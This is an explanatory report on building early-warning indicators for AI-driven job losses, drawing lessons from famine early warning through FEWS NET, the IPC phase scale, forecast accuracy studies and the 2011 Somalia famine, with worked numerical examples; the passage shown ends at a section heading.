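# Early warning indicators for rapid job losses caused by AI, and what famine early warning can teach

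## What an early warning system does and what counts as AI displacement

An early warning system routinely collects signals of a coming harm, rates the danger and warns people who can act. Such systems exist for storms, floods, disease outbreaks and famine. Donors and governments set up many of the famine systems in the 1980s, including the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the United States funds. Their record is now long enough to show where warnings help and where they are wasted.

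Economists and officials have begun to build something similar for jobs lost to AI. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, published a method for tracking unemployment in the occupations where AI does the most work, which they described as "laying this groundwork now, before meaningful effects have emerged". *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (Axios) called the method an early-warning system for a possible white-collar jobs bust. California launched a monthly tracker of unemployment claims in June 2026, and *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026) also called it an early-warning system.

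### The warning chain

*Early warning system*, a definition from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists four elements: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication, and preparedness to respond. The work can be divided into smaller steps. Someone gathers signals, such as rainfall and grain prices for famine, or benefit claims and job postings for work. Analysts decide what the signals mean together. They then assign a grade, such as one of the five phases of acute hunger on the IPC scale, so that readers can compare places and months. The grade goes to a minister, a legislature or an aid agency, where somebody decides what to do. Then money has to be released, and the food, cash or retraining has to reach people.

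UNDRR warns that failure in one component of an early warning system can make the whole system fail. For example, if officials act on only one warning in five, the system will bring help in at most one crisis in five, even if its forecasts are perfect.

Poor forecasting has mostly not been the main obstacle to preventing famine. *Managing Famine Risk*, a 2013 study from the London policy institute Chatham House, found that prediction had improved dramatically by the 1990s without a comparable improvement in prevention, and that the gap kept widening afterwards. Its main explanation was that governments and donors had political reasons to delay. Buchanan-Smith, Davies and Petty (2020), in *Food Security*, reached a similar view after comparing five African countries. Bargaining between donors and governments often determined when aid came and how much, and the warning information became peripheral.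 Better forecasts would address only the first of the four kinds of reason that *Famine early warning and response* gives for unused warnings: the nature of the information, the institutional links to decision-makers, the political climate and logistics.

By late 2021, Somalia had been through two poor rainy seasons, a third was failing across much of the country, and forecasters expected below-average rain again. Somalia was the first trial country for a new scheme of anticipatory action, meaning aid released on a forecast, before the harm peaks. Yet decision-makers told researchers they were unsure whether it was time to use it, according to Lentz and Maxwell (2022) in *How do information problems constrain anticipating, mitigating, and responding to crises?*. About 4% of a $1 billion response plan had gone to early action that year. Lentz and Maxwell, whose wider research drew on more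 than 400 interviews, propose listing the possible actions first, then asking what information each one needs. They add that information is never enough by itself, since early action also requires a contingency plan, people on the ground and access to the area.

By this standard, the AI trackers are at an early stage. They gather and analyse signals. California's office says its tracker will show where job-search support and retraining are most needed, which begins to address the later links, but neither tracker launched with a set level at which aid would begin.

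### Lead time, false alarms and misses

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm it warns of. A false alarm is a warning with no crisis after it, and a miss is a crisis with no warning before it. A trigger is a threshold set in advance that starts an agreed action when an indicator crosses it, so that nobody has to debate the decision again.

Improving one of these quantities worsens another. Suppose an index of unemployment claims stands at 100 in normal times and has risen past 110 ten times in twenty years. Six of those rises faded, one of them after passing 130. The other four became crises. In three of them, employers laid people off, and the index rose 5 points a month to a peak of 150. In the fourth, employers mostly stopped hiring, and the index never passed 125.

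| Threshold | Crises with a warning | Misses | False alarms | Lead time before the peak (layoff crises) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 months |
| 110 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 8 months |

Lowering the threshold doubles the lead time and catches the hiring crisis, but six in ten alarms are then false. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the response the alarm triggers. If a retraining scheme takes six months to start, the higher threshold gives too little warning to be useful, however accurate it is. Sending six unnecessary letters about job-search help costs little. Six unnecessary extensions of unemployment benefits across a whole state would be expensive, and officials might ignore the seventh alarm. This is a good reason to have several grades of alarm, with inexpensive actions tied to the lower ones.

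### What counts as AI displacement

AI displacement is the loss of an existing job, or of one that would have been offered, because AI does the work. AI can also reduce the hours or pay of people who stay employed. This falls outside the strict definition, but it still makes households poorer, and a system that counts only lost jobs will miss it. Lost jobs, jobs never offered, and cuts to hours or pay show up differently in the data.

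Layoffs are the easiest to see, because many of the people affected claim unemployment insurance. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), the dashboard behind the state's announcement, comes from the California Policy Lab, a university research centre. Its notes list the people missing from claims data: those who do not know they can claim, find new work quickly, leave the labor force, are self-employed, or are too young to have earned enough to qualify.

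A graduate who would have joined a firm in 2021 but now gets no reply to applications files no unemployment claim, so no office records the loss. Even the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly US household survey, can miss such people. As Anthropic points out, many young entrants have no previous occupation to list, and some stop looking for work and drop out of the unemployment count. For this reason, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) splits changes in young workers' employment into hires and separations, and compares the result with past recessions. A fall in employment caused by missing hires needs a different indicator from one caused by firings.

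*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of working hours by Dominski and Lee that used CPS data from late 2022 to early 2025. A 10-point rise in an occupation's exposure to AI was associated with 0.31 fewer hours (about 19 minutes) at the main job and a fall of 0.93 percentage points in the share of people working full time. The evidence on pay is less clear. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that its measure, which uses claims data, misses people who lose a good job and take a worse one the next week. It also cites Danish records in which chatbot use had no measurable effect on earnings, though it was near-universal in workplaces that supported it.

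The hardest part of the definition to establish is that AI caused the job loss. Claims records show that a job ended and what the job was, but not whether AI now does the work. California Policy Lab tells users to read its tracker as a descriptive signal, not as causal evidence.

### Why speed matters

The harm from a given number of job losses depends on how quickly they happen compared with how quickly people find new work. Suppose an occupation with a million workers loses 200,000 jobs, and each displaced person needs six months to find another. The number out of work at any time is roughly the monthly loss multiplied by the months of search. If the losses are spread over ten years, about 10,000 people are searching at once, or 1% of the occupation. If they happen within one year, the number rises to 100,000. The true figure would be higher, because 100,000 people competing for the same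 openings will not all find one in six months. The speed of the public response matters too, since a programme that takes a year to pass and fund would reach people in the one-year case after most of the damage.

Fast and slow shocks also pose different problems for a warning system. Anthropic contrasts the COVID-19 pandemic, when unemployment jumped so sharply that the effect was obvious without sophisticated statistics, with the growth of trade with China, whose effect on jobs economists still dispute. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, every worker in the most exposed tenth is laid off, and US unemployment rises from 4% to 13%. People would notice that without a tracker, but they might badly need a plan for responding. A slow shock leaves more time to act but may be hard to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations for years. Food crises fall somewhere between the two. Chatham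 House notes that they build over months, which makes early action possible.

Nobody knows which pattern AI will follow. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that this uncertainty is no excuse for failing to help workers today. That seems right for measures that help in any downturn, but it is less clear for expensive measures aimed only at AI, for which a warning would be most valuable.

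### Task exposure

Because there is no record of which jobs AI took, researchers sort occupations by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The most widely used exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which starts from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. The paper rates each task by whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a person needs by at least half with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would take extra software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise.

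An occupation's exposure score is the average of its task scores, with core tasks counting double. If a clerk has three core tasks that score 1, 0.5 and 0, and two minor tasks that score 1 and 0, the weighted sum is 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4. The weights add up to 8, so the clerk's exposure score is 0.5. That is just enough for California's high-exposure group, which begins at 0.49 and includes customer service representatives and software developers. Truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the low group, below 0.12.

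Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that 19% had at least half. These estimates depend heavily on the partial weight given to tasks that need extra software. In the ratings by human annotators, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the model alone, but up to 49% did when tasks that need extra software counted in full.

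The score is defined as a proxy for economic impact that does not separate helping workers from displacing them, and it was never meant to forecast layoffs. For example, authorizing drug refills scores 1, and it would score the same whether a pharmacist got through twice as many refills or the employer needed half as many pharmacists.

It is also old, since the raters had early 2023 models in mind. Lund and colleagues report that when Yin and co-authors applied the same rubric with three newer models as raters, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The disagreement was largest for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) adds that the labels carry no information about why they should stay valid as AI improves. Measuring actual use, as Anthropic does with its "observed exposure", avoids some of these problems. But *Jobs' AI Exposure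 Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) points out that usage can badly understate what AI can do wherever employers are slow to adopt it. This matters for early warning because the next losses might come from capabilities that employers aren't yet using.

### Comparing workers before and after a date

Exposure scores let economists use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how more and less exposed workers fared before and after a given date, usually the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Suppose unemployment rises from 3% to 4% among highly exposed workers and from 5% to 5.5% among barely exposed workers. The first increase is 1 percentage point and the second is 0.5, so the estimated effect of AI is the difference, 0.5 percentage points. The method assumes that without AI, unemployment would have risen by the same amount in both groups.

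In practice researchers run this as a regression:

outcome = occupation constant + year constant + b × (exposure × after) + error

Here "after" is 1 from the chosen date on and 0 before it, and b is the estimate. The estimate depends on whose exposure scores are used. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) kept the sample, controls and method the same, changed only the AI platform whose usage data defined exposure, and found that b changed.

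The method works only if both groups would have moved in parallel without AI. The business cycle can prevent this, because exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, which respond to interest rates, booms and recessions differently from jobs in construction or nursing.

Frank and colleagues show that an apparent AI effect on unemployment can depend on whether the analysis accounts for interest rates. They used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupation groups. Occupations exposed to AI normally have a much lower risk than others. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release and at about the time the US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates. A regression that dates the change to November 2022 and leaves out interest rates shows a large, highly significant AI effect. Once the model allows for exposed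 occupations reacting differently to interest rates, the AI terms explain almost nothing and are no longer significant.

This is strong evidence against attributing all job losses after November 2022 to AI, but weaker evidence that AI has had no effect. The claims records end in October 2025 and leave out most new graduates, and unemployment risk for computer occupations rose after the launch in a few states, including California.

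The business cycle can also hide job losses caused by AI. During the pandemic, unemployment rose far more among workers less exposed to AI, who more often had in-person jobs. A similar downturn would make exposed workers look safe while AI was displacing them. Anthropic also concedes that if unemployment rose for all workers in parallel, its method would not attribute the rise to AI. A warning system that tracked only the gap between the two groups could miss a general collapse in hiring, so it has to track overall unemployment too.

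## How FEWS NET and the IPC turn scattered data into five phases

Famines in Ethiopia, Sudan and West Africa killed as many as a million people in the mid-1980s. In 1985 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) set up the network now called FEWS NET to detect famines earlier. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had run a warning system since 1975, but MSF-CRASH, a research centre of the aid group Médecins Sans Frontières, likens it to a large system for analysing farm data. Farm data can miss a famine because, as the economist Amartya Sen had argued, people can starve near well-stocked markets if they lose the wages, land or animals through which they normally get food. Under his influence, the systems that opened in the Sahel and the Horn of Africa between 1985 and 1990 also collected social and economic data. Tracking only total employment would be the equivalent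 mistake for jobs, since the total can hold steady while one occupation collapses.

Donors struggled to compare hunger crises across countries because several agencies each graded hunger in their own terms. FAO analysts working on Somalia introduced the IPC in 2004 as a common scale, and a partnership of UN agencies, aid groups and regional bodies later took it over. FEWS NET helped design the scale and uses it to report its forecasts. The IPC is also a process in which working groups of officials, UN staff and aid workers in about 30 countries meet to classify districts in their own country.

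### Five phases and the 20% rule

The scale describes households first. This table follows IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021).

| Phase | What households face | Children acutely malnourished | Deaths per 10,000 people per day | Aim of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | They meet food and other basic needs in their usual ways | Under 5% | Under 0.5 | Build resilience |
| 2 Stressed | They have just enough food but cannot afford some other essentials | 5–9.9% | Under 0.5 | Protect livelihoods |
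| 3 Crisis | They have gaps in their food, or avoid them only by giving up assets they live on | 10–14.9% | 0.5–0.99 | Protect livelihoods and reduce food gaps |
| 4 Emergency | They have large gaps, or avoid them only by desperate measures such as selling off their assets | 15–29.9% | 1–1.99 | Save lives and livelihoods |
| 5 Famine | They have an extreme lack of food and almost no way left to cope | 30% or more | 2 or more | Prevent widespread death |

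Children under five count as acutely malnourished if they are far too thin for their height or have swelling caused by malnutrition. Figures for malnutrition and deaths describe a whole area, and below Phase 5 they support a classification but do not determine it.

An area's phase is the most severe one that at least 20% of its people have reached or passed. If 12% of a district's people are in Phase 4 and another 15% are in Phase 3, then 27% are in Phase 3 or worse, so the map shows the district in Phase 3. This makes maps easy to read but hides some of the worst cases, because a household can be in Phase 5 when its district is not. The IPC calls Phase 5 "Catastrophe" for households and "Famine" for areas.

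Famine has the strictest test. As FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?* sets out, an area must pass three thresholds:

- at least 20% of people have an extreme lack of food
- at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished
- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day

Deaths from violence do not count towards the death rate. In a district of 200,000 people, the death-rate threshold means 40 deaths a day, or about 7% of the population over a full year. Analysts can classify a famine "with solid evidence" if they have clear evidence for all three thresholds. If they have it for two, and the area has probably passed the third, they classify it "with reasonable evidence". The severity is the same in both cases. The 2021 manual has a similar class called "Famine Likely", for places where good data are missing.

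These thresholds make the word "famine" hard to misuse but nearly useless as a warning. According to the manual, a response at that point is late because many people will already have died. L. H. Lumey, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, argues that the death thresholds can also be too high. During the Dutch famine at the end of the Second World War, infant mortality in the big cities rose to four times its prewar level, and mortality among children aged one to four rose sevenfold. Lumey says even those death rates would fall below today's threshold for children under five.

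The useful warnings therefore come from the lower phases. An early IPC manual from FAO defended including Phase 3 on similar grounds, because it may not be the "CNN/BBC moment" with pictures of starving people, but livelihoods are already in danger. Trackers built on unemployment claims also warn late, though the problem is milder than with death rates, because people file claims only after losing their jobs.

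### How analysts build a forecast

FEWS NET publishes an outlook for the next eight months every February, June and October, and updates it in the months between. Its *How We Make Projections* breaks the work into eight steps. Analysts choose the area and period, classify the current situation and write down their assumptions about what will happen. They work out how the assumed events would affect households' income, and then their food. From this they classify the households and then the area. Finally, they list events that could change the forecast.

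The data include satellite estimates of rainfall, crop reports, food prices, wages for casual work, the condition of livestock, reports of fighting, and surveys of nutrition and deaths. Most of these are hard to interpret without comparing them with a normal year. For example, a FEWS NET (2022) outlook for Mozambique reported that maize in most of the monitored markets cost 5% to 39% less than the five-year average. It attributed a 15% rise in Manica to a probable delay in the harvest there.

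Analysts read these numbers by livelihood zone, an area where people get their food and income in similar ways. A failed rainy season that ruins maize farmers may barely affect a fishing zone on the nearby coast. District borders often cut across these zones, so FEWS NET works with both. The AI trackers use occupations in much the same way, because AI can take over one kind of work and not another.

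The written assumptions might cover how much rain will fall, what sorghum will cost in June or whether a road will stay open. According to WMO's *How climate forecasts strengthen food security*, the people who first draft the weather assumptions are not climate scientists, so FEWS NET sends the drafts for review to specialists at US government agencies and the University of California, Santa Barbara. FEWS NET (2018) also has its analysts consider how others will react, such as whether a government will import grain. Writing the assumptions down makes the forecast easier to correct. If the price of sorghum jumps in April, analysts can find the assumption it contradicts and redo the steps that depend on it.

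The result is the most likely scenario, not an average of good and bad outcomes. The main map might therefore not show a one-in-four chance of disaster, and FEWS NET has a separate kind of statement for such cases.

### Convergence of evidence

The most direct evidence of hunger comes from household surveys, but the standard questions measure different things. The Food Consumption Score measures which foods a household ate in the past week and how often. The Household Hunger Scale covers problems in getting food over the past 30 days. The reduced Coping Strategies Index counts how often people stretched their food during the past week, for instance by skipping meals. The IPC uses cut-offs to convert each score into a phase, but some cut-offs cover several phases. For example, a coping score of 19 or more could mean Phase 3, 4 or 5.

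These measures often disagree. Food Security Portal's *Right‑Sizing Food Assistance* describes a comparison across thousands of areas that found very low correlations, even between measures of similar things. Analysts can't safely assign a phase from any single measure, so the IPC uses convergence of evidence, in which they weigh all the indicators together, along with prices, harvests and local knowledge, and record how they reached their conclusion.

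The manual's rules limit how freely analysts can do this. They must grade every piece of evidence on its method and age. A survey that samples at least 25 clusters of households during the current season counts as reliable, and a smaller or older one as only somewhat reliable. To classify an area with medium confidence, a team needs one reliable or two somewhat reliable direct measures of food consumption or lost livelihoods, plus five other pieces of evidence. With slightly less evidence, it may still classify the area but may not publish how many people are in each phase. Analysts must also consider what caused each number. If measles explains a rise in child malnutrition, they should not use the rise as evidence of a food crisis.

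In an IPC analysis, the working group tries to agree on the result. According to the manual, this takes time and sometimes fails, in which case dissenting organizations can put their view on record. Disagreements about the most severe phases can go to outside reviewers. FEWS NET doesn't need consensus for its own forecasts, which it calls "IPC-compatible" because they follow the IPC's main rules. This lets it publish quickly and independently, but governments and aid agencies may feel less bound by a result they had no part in.

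Food aid can keep a district in Phase 3 that would otherwise be in Phase 4. FEWS NET marks such districts with an exclamation mark so that donors do not take the better phase as a reason to stop sending food. A job-loss tracker would need a similar mark if wage subsidies were holding layoffs down.

### A worked example: an invented district

Taro is an invented district of 200,000 people who grow sorghum, keep goats and work on larger farms for wages. In February, a reliable survey puts the share of people in Phase 3 or worse at 27% by the Food Consumption Score, 24% by the coping index and 15% by the hunger scale. The average is 22%. Child malnutrition is at 12%, which would fit Phase 3, but a measles outbreak may have raised it. One analyst points out that people in Taro always cut back on meals at this time of year, so the coping index is probably too high. The team settles on 18% and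 maps the district as Phase 2.

The team then forecasts conditions for June to September. It assumes that poor rains will halve the July harvest, that farms will offer a quarter fewer days of work at the usual wage, that sorghum will cost 50% more than normal, and that goats will give as much milk as usual.

In a normal year, the poorest households get 30% of their minimum food needs from their own fields, 60% from food bought with their wages and 10% from milk. Under these assumptions, the fields provide 15%. Wages provide 60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.5 = 30%, and milk still provides 10%, for a total of 55%. Loans and the sale of an extra goat add another 10%, which leaves a gap of 35%. The IPC's cut-offs put that gap in Phase 4, which covers gaps from 20% to just under 50%. Smaller gaps fall in Phase 3.

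The team does the same for the other groups. Poor households, for example, normally get 50% of their minimum food needs from their fields, 40% from wages and 20% from milk. All the food figures in the table are percentages of these minimum needs.

| Households | Share of people | Normal year | Forecast | With loans and extra sales | Gap | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 15% | 100 | 55 | 65 | 35 | 4 |
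| Poor | 30% | 110 | 65 | 85 | 15 | 3 |
| Middle | 35% | 150 | 90 | 110 | None, but they cut spending on seed and school fees | 2 |
| Better off | 20% | 220 | 140 | Not needed | None | 1 |

The forecast for Taro is Phase 3, with 90,000 people in need of urgent help, because 45% of people are in Phase 3 or worse. Only 15% are in Phase 4, which is too few to classify the district as Phase 4.

For the last step, the team considers what would happen if fighting closed the road to the main market and sorghum cost twice its normal price. Wages would then cover 15% of a poor household's needs instead of 20%, and its gap would widen from 15% to 20%, just enough for Phase 4. Changing this one price assumption would bring the share of people in Phase 4 to 45% and move the whole district up a phase.

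### Declaring famine and warning of it

Any famine classification by FEWS NET or an IPC working group has to go to the Famine Review Committee, which FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* describes as four to six independent experts in food security and nutrition. A review begins when a working group or one of the IPC's partner organizations concludes that an area is in famine or heading for one, or when analysts cannot agree. The committee decides whether the evidence on food, malnutrition and deaths supports the classification. It reports to the working group and the national government before its findings become public.

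This protects the credibility of the most serious claim in the system, but a review typically takes two to three weeks. In a district of 200,000 people already at the famine death rate, 560 to 840 people would die in that time. The delay should matter less if aid has already started in Phase 3 or 4, but donors do not always act on those phases, as Somalia's 2011 famine showed.

The committee can also endorse a projection that an area has not yet passed the thresholds but probably will in some future period. Under FEWS NET's *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)*, analysts issue a weaker statement, a "risk of Famine", when famine is not the most likely outcome but would follow from a credible alternative scenario. They grade the likelihood of that scenario from very low to very high. If it is low or very low, they issue no statement. If it is moderate, they issue a "risk of Famine", and if it is any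 higher, they make famine the main forecast. FEWS NET's guidance attaches no percentages to these grades, so outsiders cannot easily check whether "moderate" risks come true as often as they should.

A risk statement lasts up to eight months, and analysts reconsider it at least every four. Severe drought is always possible in the Horn of Africa, but FEWS NET issues a risk statement for it only when severe drought has become moderately likely in the coming months and could plausibly lead to famine. This seems a good rule for AI as well, because officials would soon stop reading a monthly notice that AI might cause mass unemployment some day.

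### How accurate the forecasts have been

Researchers usually test FEWS NET by comparing the phase it forecast for a place with the phase it later assigned. Choularton and Krishnamurthy (2019), in *How accurate is food security early warning?*, did this for Ethiopia from January 2011 to June 2017. They found high accuracy overall and judged it sufficient for decision-makers to trust the forecasts. Accuracy was lower in the northeast, where hunger is more common, and fell significantly during the 2015–16 El Niño, which affected different parts of the country in different ways. Results were also mixed for places moving from food security into crisis, the change that early warning systems are meant to catch.

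*Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) also found that the forecasts' accuracy dropped sharply as hunger got worse. Across 25 countries from 2009 to 2020, 84% of the forecasts were right, and the wrong ones tended to predict a more severe phase than actually occurred.

*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) tested FEWS NET's short-term forecasts since 2016 for 24 African countries and Yemen, using the network's own districts and livelihood zones. The forecasts were right about 78% of the time, compared with about 76% for a rule that just repeated the last known phase. Only 1.3% of the forecasts' errors were off by two phases or more.

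Most places stay in the same phase from one report to the next, so a high score is easy to get. Suppose that 10 districts out of 100 are about to enter crisis and the rest will stay the same. A forecaster who predicts no change anywhere will be right 90 times and miss every crisis. The 78% and the two-point lead over the no-change rule are therefore poor measures of FEWS NET's value. A better test would be how many of the deteriorations it predicted, and how often it predicted one that never came. Scoring forecasts of AI job losses during quiet years would raise the same problem.

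Accuracy also varied widely between countries. It was about 92% in Uganda and Cameroon, where conditions were more stable, but 60% in South Sudan and 57% in Somalia. In Somalia in late 2019, forecasters badly misjudged the rains, which ended a long drought with flash floods. In South Sudan, outbreaks of violence caused most of the errors. In mid-2020, FEWS NET overestimated how much the COVID-19 pandemic, a shock with no good precedent, would worsen hunger, especially in Yemen and Sudan. Mass displacement of workers by AI would also lack a good precedent.

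Some forecasts may count as errors because they prompted aid that worked, as when a forecast of Phase 4 brings enough food to keep a district in Phase 3. Hope Michelson, an economist who has studied the IPC, says of its warnings that "if they are correct, they are in a sense always wrong", in the University of Illinois' *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity*. Such cases could explain part of the lean towards severe forecasts, though these studies do not show how much.

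All of these tests also use FEWS NET's later classification as the correct answer. After the IPC asked them for an evaluation in 2021, Michelson, Erin Lentz and two colleagues examined whether IPC classifications are accurate. They interviewed more than 20 decision-makers and analysts, who commonly worried that working groups inflated the numbers. One donor pointed out that higher figures attract more money. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Lentz and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Food*) analysed nearly 10,000 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023 and found evidence of undercounting instead.

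They looked at the 20% line between Phase 2 and Phase 3, where the need for help officially becomes urgent. If working groups simply reported what they saw, the number of assessments should change smoothly from one percentage to the next. Instead, there were 46% more assessments than expected just below the line, at around 15%, and fewer than expected at around 25% and 30%.

For 1,849 of the assessments, the researchers also had the household survey results that the working groups had used. They averaged the indicators for each area, as in the 22% for Taro, and got 293.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse, compared with the working groups' count of 226.9 million. By that standard, the IPC missed 66.2 million people, more than one in five. Bunching at the 20% line explained only about 6.5% of the shortfall, so most of the undercounting happened elsewhere on the scale.

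The total depends on whether a plain average is a fair standard. A working group may have good reasons to distrust one indicator, as the analysts in Taro did. Lentz and colleagues left out each indicator in turn, and the result held. They could not rule out that some groups had lowered their figures because food aid was on its way, and could check this only in Afghanistan. The bunching is harder to explain away, because crossing 20% changes an area's label and its claim on donors' money, but not hunger itself.

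The undercounting was worse where the indicators disagreed more. In UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, suggests this is because committees fear being accused of exaggeration, so "when in doubt, they undercount". A committee grading job losses from AI would probably feel the same pressure, since its evidence would be at least as contradictory and critics would be quick to accuse it of alarmism. Publishing the indicators next to the grade would let outsiders see when the committee had chosen a lower grade out of caution.

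### Replacing analysts with machine learning

One reason to automate is that money and data are short. Governments have cut aid budgets repeatedly, and FEWS NET shut down for a time in 2025. The World Bank noted in 2026 that the latest global report on food crises had its lowest country coverage in a decade, with no usable data on acute hunger for 18 of the 65 countries and territories selected. A model could use satellite images, prices and news to fill some of these gaps, and could update its forecasts daily.

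*AI and Global Food Security*, by Curtis, Swanson and Welsh, describes a World Food Programme pilot in four countries that predicts households' food consumption over the next 60 days. Kenya's drought authority and the University of California, Berkeley, have developed a model that forecasts acute malnutrition. A World Bank project uses large language models to turn local news into frequent indicators of hunger. Concern for reputation also would not directly lead a model to keep its estimates just below 20%.

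But many of these models are trained on phases assigned by the analysts they might replace. *Predicting food crises using news streams* uses FEWS NET's phases in 37 countries as its record of past crises. *A monthly sub-national Harmonized Food Insecurity Dataset for comprehensive analysis* combines IPC and FEWS NET phases with World Food Programme surveys so that others can build predictive models. If working groups undercount hunger, a model trained on their phases will undercount it too. And if models replaced the analysts, nobody would produce new phases to check the models against.

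FEWS NET set out its position in June 2026 in *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026). Button says the network has long used machine learning and now uses large language models to analyse thousands of its old reports. She argues against full replacement partly through examples. FEWS NET once tried to count livestock in East Africa from satellite images, but the satellites passed over at noon, when the cattle were hidden under trees. Dave English, the network's principal data engineer, asks how a global model would have handled the war in Ukraine, which disrupted wheat and fertilizer exports in a way unlike anything in its data.

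Neither example is decisive. The cattle weren't in the photographs, so a human looking at the same images would have missed them too. Knowing how cattle behave helped, and a language model might know that as well. The Ukraine example is a strong objection to a statistical model trained only on past crises, but a weaker one to a model that can read the news and reason about wheat prices. Button's argument about accountability is harder to answer. When a forecast decides who gets food first, governments and aid agencies want someone they have reason to trust who can explain the assumptions behind it.

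In East Africa in 2022, some households had reached the most severe level of hunger, but representative survey data did not show it, according to a 2026 commentary in *Nature Food* by Weston Anderson of the University of Maryland and colleagues. Analysts knew the Household Hunger Scale had shortcomings there, so they also used reports of debts, livestock sales and the condition of animals. Anderson says the crisis would have come to light much later without those reports. He and his colleagues also warn that people in conflict zones sometimes manipulate data, which analysts who know the sources are better placed to notice. They recommend using more AI where data are plentiful, as in crop and climate forecasting, and to search decades of reports for situations like the present one.

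English and Tim Hoffine, another senior FEWS NET official, co-wrote the commentary, so it is not an independent assessment of whether FEWS NET needs its analysts. An independent test would need to compare analysts with current models on the cases that matter most, the months just before a district falls into crisis, using outcomes that neither side had judged. A model for predicting job losses caused by AI would also lack training data. FEWS NET has classified thousands of places over many years, including many that fell into crisis, but economists have not yet agreed on a single case of mass job loss caused by AI.

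## Somalia 2011: eleven months of warnings before famine was declared

In August 2010, forecasters confirmed the arrival of La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific Ocean that often brings drought to East Africa. On 20 July 2011, the UN declared famine in two regions of southern Somalia, and it added four more over the next two months. In the eleven months between the forecast and the first declaration, FEWS NET and the Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU), which FAO manages for Somalia, issued repeated warnings. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) reports that they produced 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to donors and aid agencies.

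The warnings were also good. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012), by Chris Hillbruner and Grainne Moloney, calls them notable for their timeliness, quantity and quality. Both worked for the organizations that issued the warnings, but outsiders agreed. *A Dangerous Delay* (Hillier and Dempsey, 2012), a report for Oxfam and Save the Children, cites ratings of "very good" to "excellent" for how well FEWS NET and a regional working group predicted the crisis.

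### Warnings and money, month by month

The rains of October to December 2010 failed completely. Crops failed, animals died and food prices rose sharply. Families who needed cash all sold weakened livestock and looked for paid work at once, so a goat or a day's labour bought less and less food. Chatham House found that the worst-affected households tended to be in areas where people relied on both crops and herds, and where this loss of buying power was steep.

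The table shows the warnings alongside the UN's appeal for Somalia, using figures from Bailey and from Hillier and Dempsey. The malnutrition figures are median rates of acute malnutrition in the southern regions.

| Date | Warnings and conditions | Money |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | First forecasts of a crisis; malnutrition at 16% | |
| November 2010 | Forecasters predict poor rains for October to December | The UN asks for $530 million for 2011 |
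| December 2010 | A regional task force calls for "pre-emptive action" to protect livelihoods | |
| January 2011 | Malnutrition at 25% | Funding for the first half of 2011 is lower than in any of the previous three years |
| February 2011 | FEWS NET warns that poor spring rains could bring a severe crisis | |
| March 2011 | FEWS NET warns of "localized famine conditions" in the worst case | |
| May 2011 | The spring rains are poor | |
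| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine | Donors have given $309 million |
| August 2011 | Malnutrition at 36% | Donors have given $625 million by 20 August; the appeal now exceeds $1 billion |

Donors gave $316 million in the month after famine was declared, more than in the previous seven months combined. None of the earlier warnings had a visible effect on funding.

The UN also failed to react, and the amount it requested stayed flat until the declaration. It had based its appeal on surveys from September 2010, before the rains failed, and had not allowed for the forecasts. Recent appeals for Somalia had also reflected what agencies thought they could deliver more than what was needed to prevent a disaster. Donors who judged need by the appeal would have seen nothing unusual. Hillier and Dempsey admit that their own organizations were late too. Oxfam made the drought a corporate priority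 only at the end of June, and Save the Children in early July.

### How many people died, and when

The main estimate of the death toll comes from Checchi and Robinson's *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (2013). According to ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)*, they estimated that the emergency caused 258,000 deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, with a range of 244,000 to 273,000. Just over half were children under five. FSNAU's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity and famine* adds that about 290,000 people in the area would have died in that period anyway, so the crisis nearly doubled the number of deaths. In January 2012, before the famine was over, Hillier and Dempsey had cited an estimate of 50,000 to 100,000.

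Deaths peaked at about 30,000 a month between May and August 2011, according to LSHTM's *Somalia famine worst in past 25 years*. At that rate, about 80,000 people died between the start of May and the declaration on 20 July. Aid groups often say that half of the deaths came before the declaration. That would require about 50,000 more deaths between October 2010 and April 2011, or about 7,000 a month, which is plausible given how fast malnutrition was rising. The researchers did not evaluate the aid effort, so their estimate does not show how many of these people earlier aid would have saved.

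### The missing link

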